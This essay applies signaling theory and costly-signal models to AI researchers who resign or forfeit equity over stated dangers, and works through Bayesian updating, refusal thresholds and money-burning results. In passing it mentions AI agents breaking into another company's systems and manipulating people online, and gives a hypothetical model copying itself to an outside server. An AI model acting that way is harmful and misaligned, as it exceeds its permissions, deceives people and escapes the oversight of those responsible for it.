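# Expert refusal as a costly signal of private information about risk

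## Why outsiders find a warning hard to judge

Expert refusal happens when a qualified person resigns, declines a post or turns down work because of a stated danger, and loses something by doing so, such as pay, shares, status or a say in how the work goes. Scientists and engineers in several fields have done this, including a series of researchers at artificial intelligence companies over the past few years. Signaling theory, which studies how an action can inform people who lack the information of the person acting, addresses whether that loss should make outsiders take the warning more seriously.

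Outsiders find a warning hard to judge first because they have less access to information than insiders do. Joe Benton, who left the safety team at the AI company Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, called the most advanced work "invisible to everyone outside the companies" and argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, conceded much the same in an open letter urging employees to quit, where he counted insiders' access to "vastly more information" than the public has among the real reasons to stay (*Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, 2026).

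Outsiders who lack an insider's access hesitate to take the insider's word because a warning can also serve the speaker or the speaker's employer. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI might kill everyone, the Croatian columnist Roša (2026) asked in *Jacobe Coxone, otkud ti?* whom the message helped. He wrote that the best advertisement for a technology company hoping for a two-trillion-dollar valuation may be a promise that its product is powerful enough to destroy humanity. The timing gave his suspicion some basis. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a stock-market listing, at a value that could approach that figure, and that its rival OpenAI was also preparing to list.

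None of this is evidence against Coxon in particular. The suspicion applies to anyone who gives a warning, and another assurance of good faith will not remove it, since a dishonest speaker would offer the same assurance. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. He also pointed out that he had given up shares by quitting two months before they vested, or became his own, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Employees can also have the opposite motive, since those who hold shares in a company about to go public have a reason to play down a danger.

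### What counts as refusing

Outsiders see resignation more often than any other form of refusal because a departure leaves a public trace. Someone who declines an offer can give up just as much, but the public seldom learns that the offer existed or what it was worth. A person who turns down a project but keeps the job tends to lose standing and influence more than salary, and only managers and colleagues see it happen. People who forfeit shares usually do so when they resign, and outsiders can judge that loss more easily because shares have a price, while nobody can say what access to important meetings was worth.

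The forms of refusal have no sharp lines between them. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a joint walk-out in which researchers could take unpaid leave or a sabbatical, walk out against company policy, or come to the office and refuse to work on anything except safety.

Many departures fall outside the definition. Someone who leaves for a better-paid job and mentions the dangers when leaving has lost nothing. A retired professor who issues a warning may be worth hearing, but has turned nothing down. Other cases are borderline because the person does not give the danger as the reason for leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who headed the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, left with a letter declaring that "the world is in peril", but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Readers of the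 letter had little they could check, and could not be sure that he left because of the peril.

### Informing the public and slowing the work

A person may refuse to work in order to deprive a project of labour, as a striker does, or to tell outsiders something. The walk-out proposal is meant to do both. Each researcher would promise to stop making AI more capable for some number of months if enough employees at every leading company made the same promise. The halt would slow development for a while, but the author expects some benefit even if it never happens. A website would publish a running count of signatories at each company, keeping their names secret. A high count would show that many insiders were ready to accept a personal loss, which the author considers a stronger statement than an open letter.

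One reader of the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case losing researchers would hardly slow it. The plan would then fail as a strike but could still succeed as a signal, because the public learns the same thing from a resignation whether or not the company fills the position. The replacement may even worry less about safety, making the project more dangerous while the public becomes better informed. Conversely, a gifted researcher who leaves quietly, citing family reasons, deprives the project of labour but gives outsiders no information.

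An outsider has to judge how much an expert's refusal raises the probability that the danger is real. That question is narrower than whether resigning does more good than staying, which insiders argue about at length and outsiders don't have to settle.

### The vocabulary of signals and beliefs

Suppose an engineer at a dam resigns and tells the town downstream that the wall may fail. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) describes the standard model for such situations, the signaling game. The sender (the engineer) knows something and acts. The receiver (the town) sees the action but not the knowledge behind it, and must respond by either draining the reservoir or carrying on as before. The outcome for both depends on the response and on the true state of the world.

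Private information is what the engineer knows and the town does not. It may be evidence, such as a log of pressure readings, or informed judgement, such as a sense, developed over twenty years, of which readings are abnormal. Judgement is harder to share, because even if the engineer leaked the log, the town would still need someone to interpret it.

An anonymous note saying "the dam is unsafe" is cheap talk, a message the sender loses nothing by sending, whether it is true or false. A resignation may be a costly signal, an action that informs because people who lack the belief it indicates have less reason to accept the loss it brings. It informs the town only if engineers with different information act differently. If engineers who have seen bad readings resign and the others stay, the outcome is separating, and the town can infer the danger from a resignation. If every engineer resigns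 at the end of the contract anyway, or none ever would, the outcome is pooling, and the town learns nothing from their actions.

Real cases fall between the two, which is why the town needs probabilities. Its prior belief is what it thinks before the resignation: say, a 10 percent chance that the dam has a serious defect. Its posterior belief is what it should think afterwards. The likelihood ratio links them. This is how many times more probable the observed act is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an engineer in this position would resign with a probability of 20 percent if the defect existed, and 5 percent if it did not, because engineers also quit over pay, boredom and bad managers. The ratio is then 4, and the rule for updating is short:

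posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an engineer is four times as likely to resign if a danger is real as if it is not. Someone who put the chance of danger at 10 percent before the resignation, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. Someone who began at 1 percent should reach only about 4 percent, so two reasonable people can see the same resignation and still disagree widely. If the engineer was equally likely to resign either way, neither person should change their estimate.

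The last distinction is between sincerity and accuracy. An engineer who resigns over a risk may sincerely believe the warning and still be wrong, perhaps after misreading a gauge. Giving up a salary is direct evidence of sincerity, since few people would sacrifice that much to spread something they think is false. It is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because accuracy depends on what the engineer knew and how well they judged it.

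Reactions to Coxon divided along this line. Roša doubted his motive. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, accepted that Coxon was acting genuinely but still disagreed with him. Lambert thinks that many employees of the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He considers complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes other disasters seriously, such as AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. His evidence about the employees is thin, since it comes from his own and his friends' dealings with them. His account of how they might go wrong is more interesting. Many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its progress, which does not guarantee that they are right about what comes next.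 People can make that mistake honestly, so forfeiting shares, however many, does not rule it out.

### Where the theory comes from

In the economic version, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring, and every applicant has reason to claim to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could solve this problem even in a model where it teaches nothing useful. Suppose one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. An amount of schooling *y* costs the first group *y*, in money and effort, and the second group half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

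If *y\** lies between 1 and 2, the less productive workers stay away, because 2 − *y\** is less than the 1 they can earn with no schooling. The more productive workers enrol, because 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. This confirms the employer's belief that the diploma identifies the more productive workers. If schooling cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the diploma would not distinguish them. Schooling therefore has to cost the more productive workers less, and a similar condition applies to refusals. Spence described the employer as moving from prior to posterior beliefs, as the town does about its dam.

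Spence remarked in passing that people who deal repeatedly with the same audience can earn a reputation for honesty, but job seekers appear too seldom for that and rely on costly signals instead. Similarly, a researcher may resign over a danger only once in a lifetime, with no record of earlier warnings for the public to check. Spence also observed that students need not think of themselves as signaling. They study because it leads to better pay, and employers draw their conclusions. In the same way, someone who resigns purely for the sake of conscience, with no audience in mind, can still inform outsiders.

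Brusse and colleagues trace similar reasoning in biology to Zahavi (1975), whose "handicap" theory deals with costly displays in animals. These displays work without any thought on either side, so a peacock's tail can signal his fitness to a peahen that has no beliefs about it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who can send any costless message to a receiver, who then makes a decision affecting them both. The sender does best by naming only the range in which the truth lies, as an insider might say "serious" without giving a number. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more the receiver can learn. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, costless messages can reveal everything when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, but are uninformative when one side's gain is the other's loss. The notes add that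 Thomas Schelling had recognized this difference by 1960.

A warning can be informative even when the speaker sacrifices nothing to give it, if the speaker wants what the public wants. But the public does not know how closely an AI researcher's interests match its own, and a visible sacrifice is valuable because of that uncertainty.

### Four things to find out

To judge the danger from an expert's refusal, outsiders need to know what the expert gave up by refusing, who else would have made the same sacrifice, what the expert knows, and what the colleagues who stayed believe.

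To judge a warning that comes with a resignation, outsiders need to know how much the person lost overall. Benton gave up a post at Anthropic and announced in the same essay that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems. His loss is the difference in value to him between the two jobs, which outsiders can only guess. Even a large loss is weak evidence of danger if people who saw no danger would have accepted it just as readily, because they were already rich, were worn out, or had wanted to leave for years.

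An insider's warning often contains less secret evidence than readers imagine. Benton cites incidents in which AI agents broke into another company's systems or manipulated people online, but these were already public when he wrote. He adds a forecast and says that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building.

Some of those colleagues have spoken publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men kept their jobs, so a reader who shares Roša's suspicion can discount their statements too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading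 companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and signing it does not show how likely the signatory thinks a disaster is.

Most employees have neither resigned nor said anything in public, and their reasons vary. Some think that their own part of the work is harmless, or that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. Others, in a description by Coxon that Bengio quotes, see a decent chance that the whole thing will spiral out of control, and have accepted that the race will go on whether they take part or not. From outside, they all look the same as colleagues who see no danger. According to the walk-out proposal, the public probably infers from the researchers' continued presence that the danger cannot be so bad.

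## When a sacrifice makes a warning credible

If people who have seen alarming evidence and people who have not want the same response from the public, the public cannot tell them apart by what they say. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why with the example of a firm, Rayco, and an applicant, Sally. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give Sally the job that suits her ability, which only she knows. If an able Sally would find the undemanding job boring, and a less able Sally would find the demanding one too stressful, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can learn her ability by asking her.

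Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim to be able whether or not she is, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and relies on what it already believed. This hurts Sally if she is able, because she cannot show that she is telling the truth.

A researcher with real evidence of danger can also fail to convince the public. Some insiders may want to alarm the public whatever the evidence, because they resent an employer, favour regulation on other grounds or enjoy attention. If people assume that anyone who gives a warning would have given it regardless of the evidence, they have no reason to change their minds.

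Crawford and Sobel showed that a vague message can still inform when interests conflict only in part. Farrell and Rabin explain why a vague message can stay credible when an exact figure does not. Suppose a researcher wants the public to believe that the chance of disaster is five percentage points higher than it is. If the public learns to subtract five points from the researcher's figure, the researcher can add ten. But if the only choices are "slight", "serious" and "near certain", choosing the next word up may provoke a much stronger reaction than the researcher wants.

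Ignoring all talk is also always consistent with rationality. If listeners treat every message as noise, speakers have no reason to make their messages informative, so the listeners are right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language rarely behave this way. Listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Roša asked a similar question about Coxon's warning.

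### When words are enough

A warning can sometimes be credible without a sacrifice. If a dam engineer lives with her children just below the wall, and everyone in town knows it, a false alarm would disrupt her own life as much as anyone's. The town therefore has good reason to believe her warning, and resigning would add little to its credibility.

A warning can also be credible without a sacrifice if listeners can check it. For example, they could use logs to check a researcher's claim that a model copied itself to an outside server on a certain date. The check need not be very reliable. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, considers speakers who can either present real evidence or fabricate it at slightly greater cost. Even that slight difference can keep communication informative when listeners rarely catch a fabrication.

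The law can make the difference larger by punishing lies. A sworn statement to a regulator may take an honest witness only an afternoon. Suppose a liar would gain an amount *g* by deceiving the regulator, and investigators would expose the lie with probability *q* and impose a penalty *F*. The liar then expects to lose more than they gain if *qF* exceeds *g*. Such penalties work best for statements about events. A court would struggle to convict a researcher of perjury for putting the chance of extinction at 20 percent rather than 5, and outsiders often find the forecast the hardest part of a warning to judge.

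Many people also dislike lying even when they could get away with it. In *Money talks?*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) describe a model in which speakers dislike sending a message more the further it is from the truth. Speakers with low or moderate values to report overstate them a little, and listeners who expect this can infer the true values. But the scale has a maximum, so everyone whose evidence is bad enough gives the same maximum warning, and listeners cannot tell these speakers apart. In arguments about AI, the maximum is presumably human extinction. A researcher who has already predicted extinction cannot give a stronger warning in words but can still make a sacrifice.

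### A simple model of refusing

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out the influence a person can keep by staying. A researcher believes a project will end in disaster with probability *p*. Refusing to take part means giving up pay, shares and status worth *c* to them. If they take part and the disaster comes, they bear a burden *d*, such as guilt or blame. Refusing is worth *v* to them if the danger is real and the public heeds the warning.

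Staying is therefore worth −*pd*, and refusing is worth *pv* − *c*. The researcher refuses if

*p*(*d* + *v*) > *c*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *c*/(*d* + *v*). That fraction is the refusal threshold, the probability of disaster at which this person becomes willing to refuse.

If *c* is 2, *d* is 6 and *v* is 4, all measured in years of salary, the threshold is 2/10, or 20 percent. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent would give up 2 by refusing and gain 1, and so stays. One who puts it at 30 percent would give up 2 and gain 3, and so refuses. An outsider who sees the refusal learns only that the researcher's estimate is above 20 percent. Even that requires some idea of *d* and *v*, which nobody can observe directly.

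The refusal is informative because its net value, *p*(*d* + *v*) − *c*, rises with *p*. In the example, refusing is worth −2 to a researcher who sees no danger and +8 to one who is certain of disaster. The value crosses zero once, at *p* = 20 percent. Economists call this property single crossing. If everyone has the same *c*, *d* and *v*, researchers below the crossing point stay and those above it refuse, so the outcome is separating.

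Fatalism can make refusal a less reliable signal of risk. The resigned colleagues whom Coxon described may feel little guilt about taking part (*d*) and expect little good from a warning (*v*). If both are close to zero, no probability of disaster (*p*) is high enough to make them refuse. If the most pessimistic employees also tend to be the most fatalistic, refusing becomes more attractive as *p* rises and then less attractive again. The moderately worried would refuse, while the most worried would stay, as would those who see no danger.

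Refusing costs everyone the same here, unlike schooling in Spence's model, and worried researchers refuse because they gain more from it. Brusse and colleagues point out that a difference in benefits can make a signal credible, just as a difference in costs can. A religious society can require the same initiation of every recruit and still deter people who plan to leave soon, because they wouldn't be members long enough to make it worthwhile. For AI researchers the cost may differ too, because shares that pay out in five years are worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe in three.

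The public's attitude also affects who refuses, because *v* depends on whether anyone listens. If the researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people will listen, *v* counts for 2 instead of 4, and the threshold rises from 20 to 25 percent. If the researcher expects everyone to ignore the warning, the threshold is 33 percent. A sceptical public will therefore see fewer refusals, but those who do refuse will be more worried on average.

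### When refusing brings a private gain

Now suppose that refusing also brings a private gain *a*, such as fame or a good job elsewhere, that is worth the same whether or not the danger is real. The researcher refuses if *p*(*d* + *v*) + *a* > *c*, so the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(*d* + *v*). A gain of 1 lowers it from 20 to 10 percent. A gain of 2 lowers it to zero, and with any larger gain everybody refuses, even people who see no danger.

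The outcome is then pooling, even though all of these people really did give up two years' salary. The worried still gain more from refusing than the unworried do, but both now gain, so refusing no longer distinguishes between them.

A private gain weakens a warning less if outsiders know about it, because they can subtract it from what the expert gave up. Fame is worth about the same to experts who are worried and those who are not, but some gains appeal more to the worried. A job like Benton's at METR is probably more attractive to someone who fears AI than to someone who does not. To that extent, it acts like *v* and helps outsiders tell the two apart.

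### How far one refusal should move an outsider

People weigh guilt, money and public safety differently, so some worried insiders stay and a few unworried ones leave. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the evidence inside a company is alarming and an 80 percent chance that it is reassuring. Suppose also that 30 percent of insiders would refuse after seeing alarming evidence, and 3 percent after seeing reassuring evidence. The outsider then learns that one insider, chosen at random, has refused.

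Among 1,000 such companies, 200 have alarming evidence, and the chosen insider refuses in 60 of those. The other 800 have reassuring evidence, and the chosen insider refuses in 24. Since 60 of the 84 refusals come from companies with alarming evidence, a refusal should raise the outsider's belief that the evidence is alarming from 20 percent to about 71 percent.

If insiders could warn the public without sacrificing anything, far more of them would. Suppose 90 percent would speak if their evidence was alarming and 85 percent if it was reassuring. The 1,000 companies would then produce 180 warnings from insiders with alarming evidence and 680 from insiders with reassuring evidence, so one warning would raise the outsider's belief that the evidence was alarming to only about 21 percent.

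The likelihood ratio is 10 for the refusal and about 1.06 for the speech. If the ratio stays the same, how often insiders refuse doesn't affect how much each refusal raises belief. If only 3 percent of alarmed insiders and 0.3 percent of reassured insiders would refuse, refusals would be ten times rarer, but each would still raise belief to 71 percent.

A refusal is a much weaker signal of risk if even a few insiders gain by leaving. Suppose one insider in ten has an outside offer so good that they would leave whatever the evidence showed, while the rest behave as before. Then 37 percent refuse if the evidence is alarming and about 13 percent if it is reassuring. A refusal now raises an observer's belief that the evidence is alarming to only 42 percent.

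The 71 percent is the probability that the evidence is alarming, which is not quite the probability of disaster, since insiders can misread what they see. It also assumes that the insider was chosen at random, whereas newspapers report on whoever resigns, and someone usually resigns from a company with thousands of employees.

### Why a higher price can mean a weaker signal

The cost of refusing separates worried people from everyone else only if the worried still gain by refusing and everyone else would lose. If the cost is too high, nobody refuses. For example, when *d* + *v* is 10, a researcher who would have to give up twelve years' salary would stay even if certain of disaster.

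In a real company a few people might refuse even at that price, because they are so rich or so eager to leave that the loss means little to them. Suppose 1 percent of insiders with alarming evidence refuse, and 0.5 percent of those with reassuring evidence. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, and a refusal raises belief that the evidence is alarming from 20 percent to 33 percent. This far more expensive refusal is weaker evidence than the one that cost two years' salary, because the higher price deters ordinary worried employees, and many of the people who still refuse would have done so whatever their evidence.

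In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) found such an upper limit in a model of two groups that distrust each other. Before both sides decide whether to fight, a member of one group can make a sacrifice to send the other a reassuring message. Some groups always fight and may send the message as a trick. If mutual peace is worth 1 to a peaceful sender who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other group always fights, the sender will give up no more than 0.4. Greater mistrust lowers that limit, so people stop making the sacrifice when reassurance is most needed. An insider who expects the public to ignore a warning has the same reason to keep quiet.

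When the cost of a message is below the limit, reducing it further makes the other side less likely to respond peacefully in the equilibrium that Gyarmathy and Lukyanov construct. Free messages convey nothing in their basic model. Messages become partly informative again if they cost peaceful senders less than the other kind, however small the difference, whereas a large cost that falls on everyone may not have this effect.

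Honest signals can therefore require almost no sacrifice. Brusse and colleagues give the example of a prison gang's tattoo. A loyal member gives up very little by getting one, but rival prisoners might kill a deserter who had it, so people who plan to desert avoid getting one. The sworn statement works in the same way, since making it is risky mainly for liars.

The model in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a sacrifice that honest people make and a penalty that only bluffers would face. A state wants to deter an attack. A resolute state would fight back and an irresolute one would give in, but both want to look resolute. In one example, the disputed object is worth 0.8 to an irresolute state, and looking resolute would deter 40 percent of challengers. A successful bluff is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. A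 resolute state must spend at least that much, perhaps on military exercises, to make bluffing unprofitable.

Alternatively, the state can make a public threat that damages its reputation only if a challenger attacks and the state then backs down. A bluffer would be attacked 60 percent of the time, so the penalty must be at least 0.53 to offset the expected gain of 0.32 from bluffing. With a penalty that large, no state ever incurs it, because resolute states carry out their threats and irresolute ones don't make them. If the largest possible penalty is below 0.53, irresolute states have a reason to bluff again.

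A researcher can try something similar by making a public prediction that events will soon test. This is a large risk for a researcher who is bluffing but a small one for a researcher who is honest and well informed. The method works poorly for a disaster that may be ten years away, or that would leave nobody to check the prediction.

The sacrifice can shrink almost to nothing if people commit themselves before they know what they will have to report. Sawada and colleagues consider a state that fixes its signaling rule in advance, for instance by law. Because an irresolute state cannot break the rule, the sacrifice only has to be large enough to be visible, not large enough to discourage imitation. In the same example, the state sacrifices 0.1, the smallest amount available, instead of at least 0.32. The sacrifice can even signal a lack of resolve. If the state is more likely than not to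 turn out resolute, the rule that requires the least sacrifice on average is for a resolute state to do nothing and an irresolute one to make the sacrifice.

A safety team could in principle commit in advance to sending a regulator a particular notice whenever a test goes badly. Most people who resign have made no such commitment and decide after seeing the evidence, so the sacrifice must still be large enough to deter imitators who lack such evidence.

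### Burned money

Economists have studied a pure form of sacrifice, in which the sender publicly destroys money. This benefits nobody and costs the sender the same whatever the truth is. Forfeiting shares comes fairly close. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to let an informed sender talk, burn money or do both.

The experiment by de Haan and colleagues uses a version that is easy to calculate. The truth is a number *t* between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and it represents how bad the insider's evidence is. The public wants its response to equal *t*, while the insider wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* measures the conflict of interest. Each side loses the square of the distance between the response and its own ideal.

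With *b* at 1, words can at best convey whether *t* is above or below 3, and once *b* exceeds 2.5, they convey nothing. Burning money can reveal *t* exactly in either case. If each insider burns 2*bt*, the public can work out *t* from the amount, and nobody gains by burning more or less. With *b* at 1, an insider whose evidence is at 4 burns 8, and one whose evidence is at 9 burns 18. The insider with worse evidence is willing to burn more because a weak response would hurt them more, which is single crossing again.

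Full revelation serves the insider poorly, however. With *b* at 1, the insider's average loss is 11, including the burned money, compared with about 9.3 from saying nothing and about 4.1 from the most informative use of words. Karamychev and Visser (2016), in *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning*, proved under general assumptions that a sender who could choose the equilibrium would never burn money to reveal everything. Resignations also reveal only part of what an insider knows, since they show only that someone's estimate is above a threshold.

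Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in the main theorem of Austen-Smith and Banks. They had claimed that senders with high values of *t* could always start to reveal themselves by burning money while the other senders kept using the same number of distinct messages. Kartik showed that the other senders may have to use one fewer message, but confirmed that burning money can still reveal everything.

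He also proved that burning money does not make talk informative when it otherwise would not be. If two insiders burn the same amount but tell different stories, the public can respond differently to those stories only in situations where talk could have been informative without any burning, except in a knife-edge case. The sacrifice itself is informative, but it does not make everything else the person says credible. A researcher who forfeits shares may convince outsiders that they are worried, but their account of what went wrong inside the company still needs other support.

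How much a sender can burn also limits what they can show. Kartik proved a conjecture that if nobody can burn more than a very small sum, the possible outcomes are almost the same as with words alone. An employee with modest savings and no shares may be as worried as a founder but have much less to give up to prove it.

These results assume that insiders with worse evidence want a stronger response. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, drop that assumption and consider senders who care only about what the receiver does, whatever the truth. In their example, a salesman earns 1 if the customer buys, and the customer buys only if at least 50 percent confident in the product. A salesman with a good product can show that it is good by burning 1, which is his entire profit. If he burned any less, a salesman with a bad product would copy him. Burning can inform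 the customer in this case, but it never leaves the salesman better off than talk alone.

The arrangement is also fragile because both salesmen are exactly indifferent between burning 1 and doing nothing. The customer learns something only if each happens to do what the customer expects. Barton showed that this kind of communication generally fails once senders have small private preferences unrelated to the truth. The equivalent in the refusal model is a researcher whose *d* and *v* are zero, who would leave only for the private gain.

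A slight dislike of lying can make a sacrifice useful again. Barton gives the example of a broker who earns more when a client trades more. If the broker slightly dislikes lying, burning money can sometimes work better than talk alone. Caring about the listener helps less reliably. In another of his examples, a salesperson who cares a little about the customer can no longer persuade at all, because persuasion would require the customer to risk an expensive mistake.

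Burning money can also help a self-interested sender if somebody else enforces it. In Liu and Yu's model, the sender reports to a mediator, who has promised in advance which message to pass on and how much money to destroy for each possible report. The mediator can attach the heavy losses to reports that senders rarely make, which makes the more persuasive reports credible. For example, if a customer starts out 30 percent confident in a product and the mediator can burn up to 2, the salesman's expected profit is about 0.27 instead of zero. A researcher who resigns has no such mediator and has to bear the loss directly.

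When de Haan and colleagues had people play the game in a laboratory, the participants relied mostly on free messages, which were more informative than the standard theory predicts. As the conflict of interest grew, free messages became less effective, and senders with high values of *t* started to burn money to support exaggerated claims. They burned much less than was needed to reveal the truth exactly, but receivers still gave their messages more credit. Of the models the researchers tested, the one in which people dislike lying fitted the data best, although it does not explain why anyone burned money.

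## What AI researchers give up when they refuse

In the model of refusing, a single number, *c*, represents everything a researcher gives up. At an AI company, that includes at least six things: unvested shares, vested shares they could lose by leaving, future salary, professional standing, access to computing power and unreleased models, and influence over the company's decisions.

### The loss caused by leaving now

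Past pay does not belong in *c*. Suppose a researcher has earned $6 million at a company over five years, all her shares have vested, and a safety institute offers her a job with the same total pay as her current one. She loses no money by resigning, because she keeps the $6 million either way.

Her colleague joined four months ago and has earned $100,000. The company has promised him $400,000 in shares, all of which vest in two months. He would otherwise stay two more years, and the best job he can find outside the industry pays $150,000 a year less. Resigning today therefore costs him $700,000, of which $400,000 is shares and $300,000 is salary, although he has earned a sixtieth of what she has.

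If he waits two months, his shares vest. Resigning then costs him only the lower salary for the remaining 22 months, or $275,000. An outsider who knew the two researchers' job titles and the company's valuation, but not the vesting date, would probably guess that she had made the larger sacrifice.

The amount he gives up also depends on how long he would have stayed. If he was going to leave next week anyway, he gives up only a week's pay, because he would have left before his shares vested. Only he knows his plans, and he has a reason to keep them to himself if he wants people to think his warning cost him a lot of money.

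### How wealth changes the weight of a loss

Economists often assume that the value people get from wealth rises with its logarithm, so that equal percentage changes matter equally. Suppose two researchers each forfeit shares worth $1 million. One has $500,000 and would have had $1.5 million by staying, which is three times as much. The other has $20 million and would have had $21 million, which is 5 percent more. On the logarithmic scale, the first loses ln 3, or about 1.10, and the second loses ln 1.05, or about 0.05. The loss is roughly 22 times as large for the poorer researcher, and the richer one would have to forfeit $40 million to match it.

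Wealth has a large effect on the refusal threshold. With *c* at 2 and *d* + *v* at 10, the poorer researcher's threshold is 20 percent. If the two differ only in wealth, the richer one's *c* is about 0.09, and the threshold is under 1 percent. An outsider who sees the poorer researcher resign can infer that this person thinks disaster is fairly likely, whereas the richer researcher might resign over a very slight worry.

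The percentage of a person's wealth they sacrifice is a better guide than the dollar amount, although logarithmic utility is only a convention and some people get rich because they care about money more than others do. Wealth matters much less for losses that money cannot replace.

### Shares and salary

Outsiders can sometimes tell from a person's employment dates and the company's vesting rule that the person forfeited unvested shares, but the size of the grant is usually private. Someone who leaves normally can't recover these shares from the old employer, though a new employer may offer its own. Other AI companies are best able to make such an offer, so a researcher who refuses the whole line of work gives up that chance as well.

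*'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) profiled Andrew Ho, who worked at OpenAI for eight months and afterwards held about $700,000 of its shares, or close to $90,000 for each month of work. Ho left because he thought the AI companies were tremendously overvalued, not because he thought the work was dangerous, but his case shows why it is hard to measure what a refusal costs. Someone who thinks the shares are worth half their market price gives up, in their own eyes, half as much by forfeiting them. An outsider can look up the market price, but the signal depends on what the leaver thought the shares were worth.

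The value of forfeited shares can also change after the decision. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, the company was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to the Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*. By September its expected valuation was approaching $2 trillion. Unvested shares worth $500,000 in February would then have been worth nearly $2.9 million, ignoring dilution. But someone who forfeited them in February was choosing to give up $500,000 and the hope of more. Judging that sacrifice by the later share price overstates it if the shares rise and understates it if they collapse.

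Researchers who leave an AI company normally keep their vested shares, so the shares count towards what they give up only when leaving, or speaking out afterwards, puts them at risk. The clearest example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024 and declined to sign an exit agreement that forbade him to criticise the company. He believed that he would lose his vested shares as a result. They were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the terms became public, and he kept the shares.

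He kept his shares, so a list of what people actually lost would show no lost equity for him. But the strength of his refusal as a signal depends on the loss he expected when he refused to sign. That was the full $1.7 million if he was sure OpenAI would cancel the shares, and half that if he thought there was an even chance the company would relent. Once the company has publicly relented, the next person to decline such an agreement risks much less, so their refusal conveys less information.

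Vested shares can also lose value if the warning frightens investors. This loss is usually small for one employee. A researcher who keeps $1 million of shares loses $10,000 if their resignation lowers the company's value by 1 percent. A founder with a few billion dollars in the company would lose tens of millions from the same drop, but is rich enough to bear it.

Lost salary is harder to estimate on the day of a resignation, because it depends on the difference between the old pay and the pay in the next job. Outsiders can often see where the person goes but rarely on what terms. Their estimate improves with time, and someone still doing modestly paid work two years after leaving a laboratory has shown a larger sacrifice than outsiders could see in the first week. A skilled researcher can stop most of this loss at any time by returning to a well-paid job, but can't recover the pay already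 missed. Salary also tends to matter least to long-serving employees, whose shares may be worth many times their annual pay.

### Standing, access and influence

A researcher who resigns can lose the respect of former colleagues and gain the respect of other people. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the researcher's standing has risen or fallen overall, or by how much. Lost standing can recover, particularly if later events support the warning. Money does little to protect a researcher's standing, but an established reputation helps a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, did not need a reference from Google when he left in 2023. A researcher two years out of graduate school may need references from the managers whose conduct she is criticising.

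A researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to its computing power and unreleased models. The public knows this but does not know how much access each person had, and an official allocation can be misleading. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team never received it, and its two leaders left in 2024. Someone in that position gives up less access by resigning than the promise suggests.

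A researcher who leaves can regain much of this access only by joining another leading company, or some of it by working for an outside body that the companies allow to test their systems. Personal wealth hardly helps, because someone with $20 million can rent a lot of computing power but cannot buy access to a model that a company keeps private. For a rich researcher, losing access may therefore be a greater sacrifice than forfeiting shares. The loss is greatest for people whose research requires such models. A safety researcher who studies the newest systems may give up a research programme along with the job.

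The least visible thing researchers give up is influence inside their company, and wealth does not make up for losing it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the company's politics. Only people still on staff could join in the pressure on the president. Without the messages, outsiders would have had little way of knowing that employees had such power. People who leave may gain influence over the public or legislators, but they seldom regain influence inside the company without returning.

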